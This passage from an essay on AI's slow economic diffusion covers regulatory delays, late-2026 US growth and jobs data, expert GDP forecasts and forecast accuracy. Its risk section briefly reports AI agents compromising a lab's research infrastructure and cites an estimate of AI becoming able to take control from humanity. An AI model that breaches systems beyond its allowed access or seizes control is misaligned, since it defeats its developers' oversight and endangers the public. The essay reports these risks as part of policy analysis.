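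Formal procedures are harder to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Pfizer's COVID vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly in part because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Legislators can change rules like this, but that also takes time.

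If an AI can argue convincingly for anything, regulators learn little about whether a claim is true from how convincingly the AI argues for it. Careful regulators would want to rely on tests and on experience with real users, and some of that evidence takes years to collect.

These delays can matter even if they are small. If procedures, trials and negotiations that AI can't speed up make up a fifth of a ten-year lag, AI can't reduce the lag below two years. A two-year lag would still mean a fast impact takeoff by historical standards. So superhuman AI would probably shorten the lag a great deal, but it is hard to see how it could eliminate the lag while leaving people in charge of the decisions.

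### The US economy in late 2026

AI's abilities have recently improved much faster than the economy has changed. AI's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). American output per hour of work rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average rate since 1947.

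| Measure | Recent change |
|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | About $30 billion at the end of 2025, $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US output per hour, outside farming | Up 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| US GDP growth, annual rate | 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, 4.3% in the third |
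| US unemployment | 4.1% in October 2026, 4.0% in November |

The 4.3% growth rate in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) is weak evidence that an impact takeoff has started. Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that growth also reached 4% in one quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.2% by the end of that year. One reason for the latest figure was heavy business investment in AI facilities and software. A new data center adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive.

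Even that contribution is smaller than it seems. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which discusses the government's first estimate of 3.4% growth, notes that much of the AI spending went on imports, which don't count towards American output. The biggest change from the previous quarter came from goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly productivity figures are too volatile for us to infer much about AI from one good quarter.

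The job market is just as hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell because the labor force shrank, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force had lost a million people over the previous year. One economist concluded that employers were running out of people to hire. The totals don't show whether people retired, left the country or gave up looking for work, so they are poor evidence for or against job losses from AI. AI investment helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month.

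These figures show that AI had not yet transformed the American economy. All three versions of slow spread begin with a period in which little happens, so we can't tell from the figures which one, if any, is under way. Firms may also spend money and staff time on reorganizing before their output rises, which would make productivity look worse at first.

The effect Cowen expects, about half a percentage point of growth a year, also couldn't be detected in the statistics. The government revised its estimate for a single quarter by 0.9 percentage points, almost twice that amount. If growth varies by about two points from year to year, it would take roughly 60 years of data to distinguish an average of 2.5% from one of 2% with the usual statistical confidence. Growth of 10% a year would be obvious much sooner.

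### Growth forecasts if AI progress is rapid

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked groups including economists, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) what would happen to the American economy if AI improved very quickly. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario describes what AI can do but doesn't specify how widely people use it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

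The table shows each group's median forecasts of annual GDP growth. The range runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

| Group | All scenarios, 2045–2049 | Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid progress, 2045–2049 | Range for rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
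| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Economists expect AI that can do almost everything to add only about one percentage point to growth. A ten-year lag can't explain this, because in the rapid scenario it would end well before 2045. The forecast makes more sense if the economists expect weak links to limit output for decades. They also expect care and service jobs to rise from 46% of the labor force to 57% by 2050 in this scenario, which is consistent with the cost disease. Another possibility is a burst of growth in the 2030s that ends before 2045, which the survey's questions would have missed.

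In written explanations of their survey answers, many economists mentioned the long delays before electricity and computers raised productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also lists an aging population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants among the obstacles they cited. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. The most optimistic respondents expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

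Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better AI alone would not settle the dispute. The survey is also less representative than its size suggests, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed it. But reweighting the economists' answers to match the invited group made little difference.

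### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By Todd's account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that figure by July.

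Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but still predicted that AI would score only 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 53% a year earlier.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were too cautious about AI's capabilities but right that it would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. This fits the view that AI will arrive early and spread slowly. It is weak evidence, however, because people who expected a rapid transformation in the 2030s could also have predicted little effect by 2026. The forecasters also underestimated adoption. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

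Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. However, forecasters underestimated the cybersecurity score by 20 percentage points. Their general accuracy suggests that people can extend a known trend by a year, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict when a trend will speed up.

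### Why slow spread need not mean low risk

An AI system whose goals conflict with those of its developers could cause harm from inside the laboratory that trained it, even if hospitals and law firms hadn't adopted it. OpenAI's agents had already compromised the company's research infrastructure by July 2026, when few businesses had handed whole jobs to AI.

Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would become able to take control from humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He called this number especially uncertain. Adding that much corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, but he expected that AI able to take control could do at least 60% of them, and probably more than 85%. In that scenario, most of the economy would have changed little by the time AI could take control.

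Criminals and hostile governments don't have to wait for wide adoption either. They need access to only one capable model, and they can skip the legal reviews and staff training that delay its use in a bank. Slow adoption could even help them. If banks take years to approve AI that finds flaws in their software, attackers may have similar tools for much of that time.

Weak links make this problem worse because, as Jones notes, an attacker may need to break only one, such as the security of a virology laboratory. In the earlier two-input example with an elasticity of 0.3, increasing one input tenfold raises output by only 34%, but cutting that input by 90% reduces output by 87%.

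Slow spread reduces some risks. If AI doesn't yet control power grids or approve bank transfers, its mistakes can do less damage, and a misaligned system has fewer machines and accounts within easy reach. Early users also find faults before everyone depends on the technology. Slow spread protects against accidents in ordinary use much more than it protects against an AI or a person that deliberately breaks into other systems.

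### What governments would have time to do

Slow spread would give governments more time to deal with effects that depend on adoption. If 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation shrinks by 7% in three years and 22% in ten, without any layoffs. Governments could also try AI in a few courts or hospitals before changing the rules for all of them, and would have longer to reform taxes that depend heavily on wages.

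Policymakers might not use the time that a slow spread of AI would give them. Almost 72% of the economists in the survey supported a retraining program for workers who lose their jobs to automation. They expected it to raise the share of adults in the labor force by one percentage point if AI progress is rapid. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave the program only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

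Some dangers begin as soon as AI is capable enough, so slow spread gives no extra time to prepare for them. Before such AI exists, governments and developers would need to protect models from theft, test them for hidden goals, prepare for engineered diseases and decide who may control the most powerful systems. If a lower compute requirement brings capable AI forward by nine years, they have nine fewer years to do this.

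Some of these preparations can't wait for advice from better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries so that no single group can control advanced AI. It also recommends removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI tools, but warns that quick decisions can be worse. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that the United States would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

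When AI changes daily life only slowly, voters and politicians can also miss how capable it has become. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a typical manager who uses AI mainly as a search engine and to write better emails. Employees at AI labs, meanwhile, work with new models weeks before the public sees them. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and issued a warning. Within two days, politicians from both parties called for action, although the economic data had not suddenly changed.

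A government that waited for unemployment or productivity to change could therefore respond years too late. To act in time, officials would need to know what AI companies' models can do, including unreleased models.
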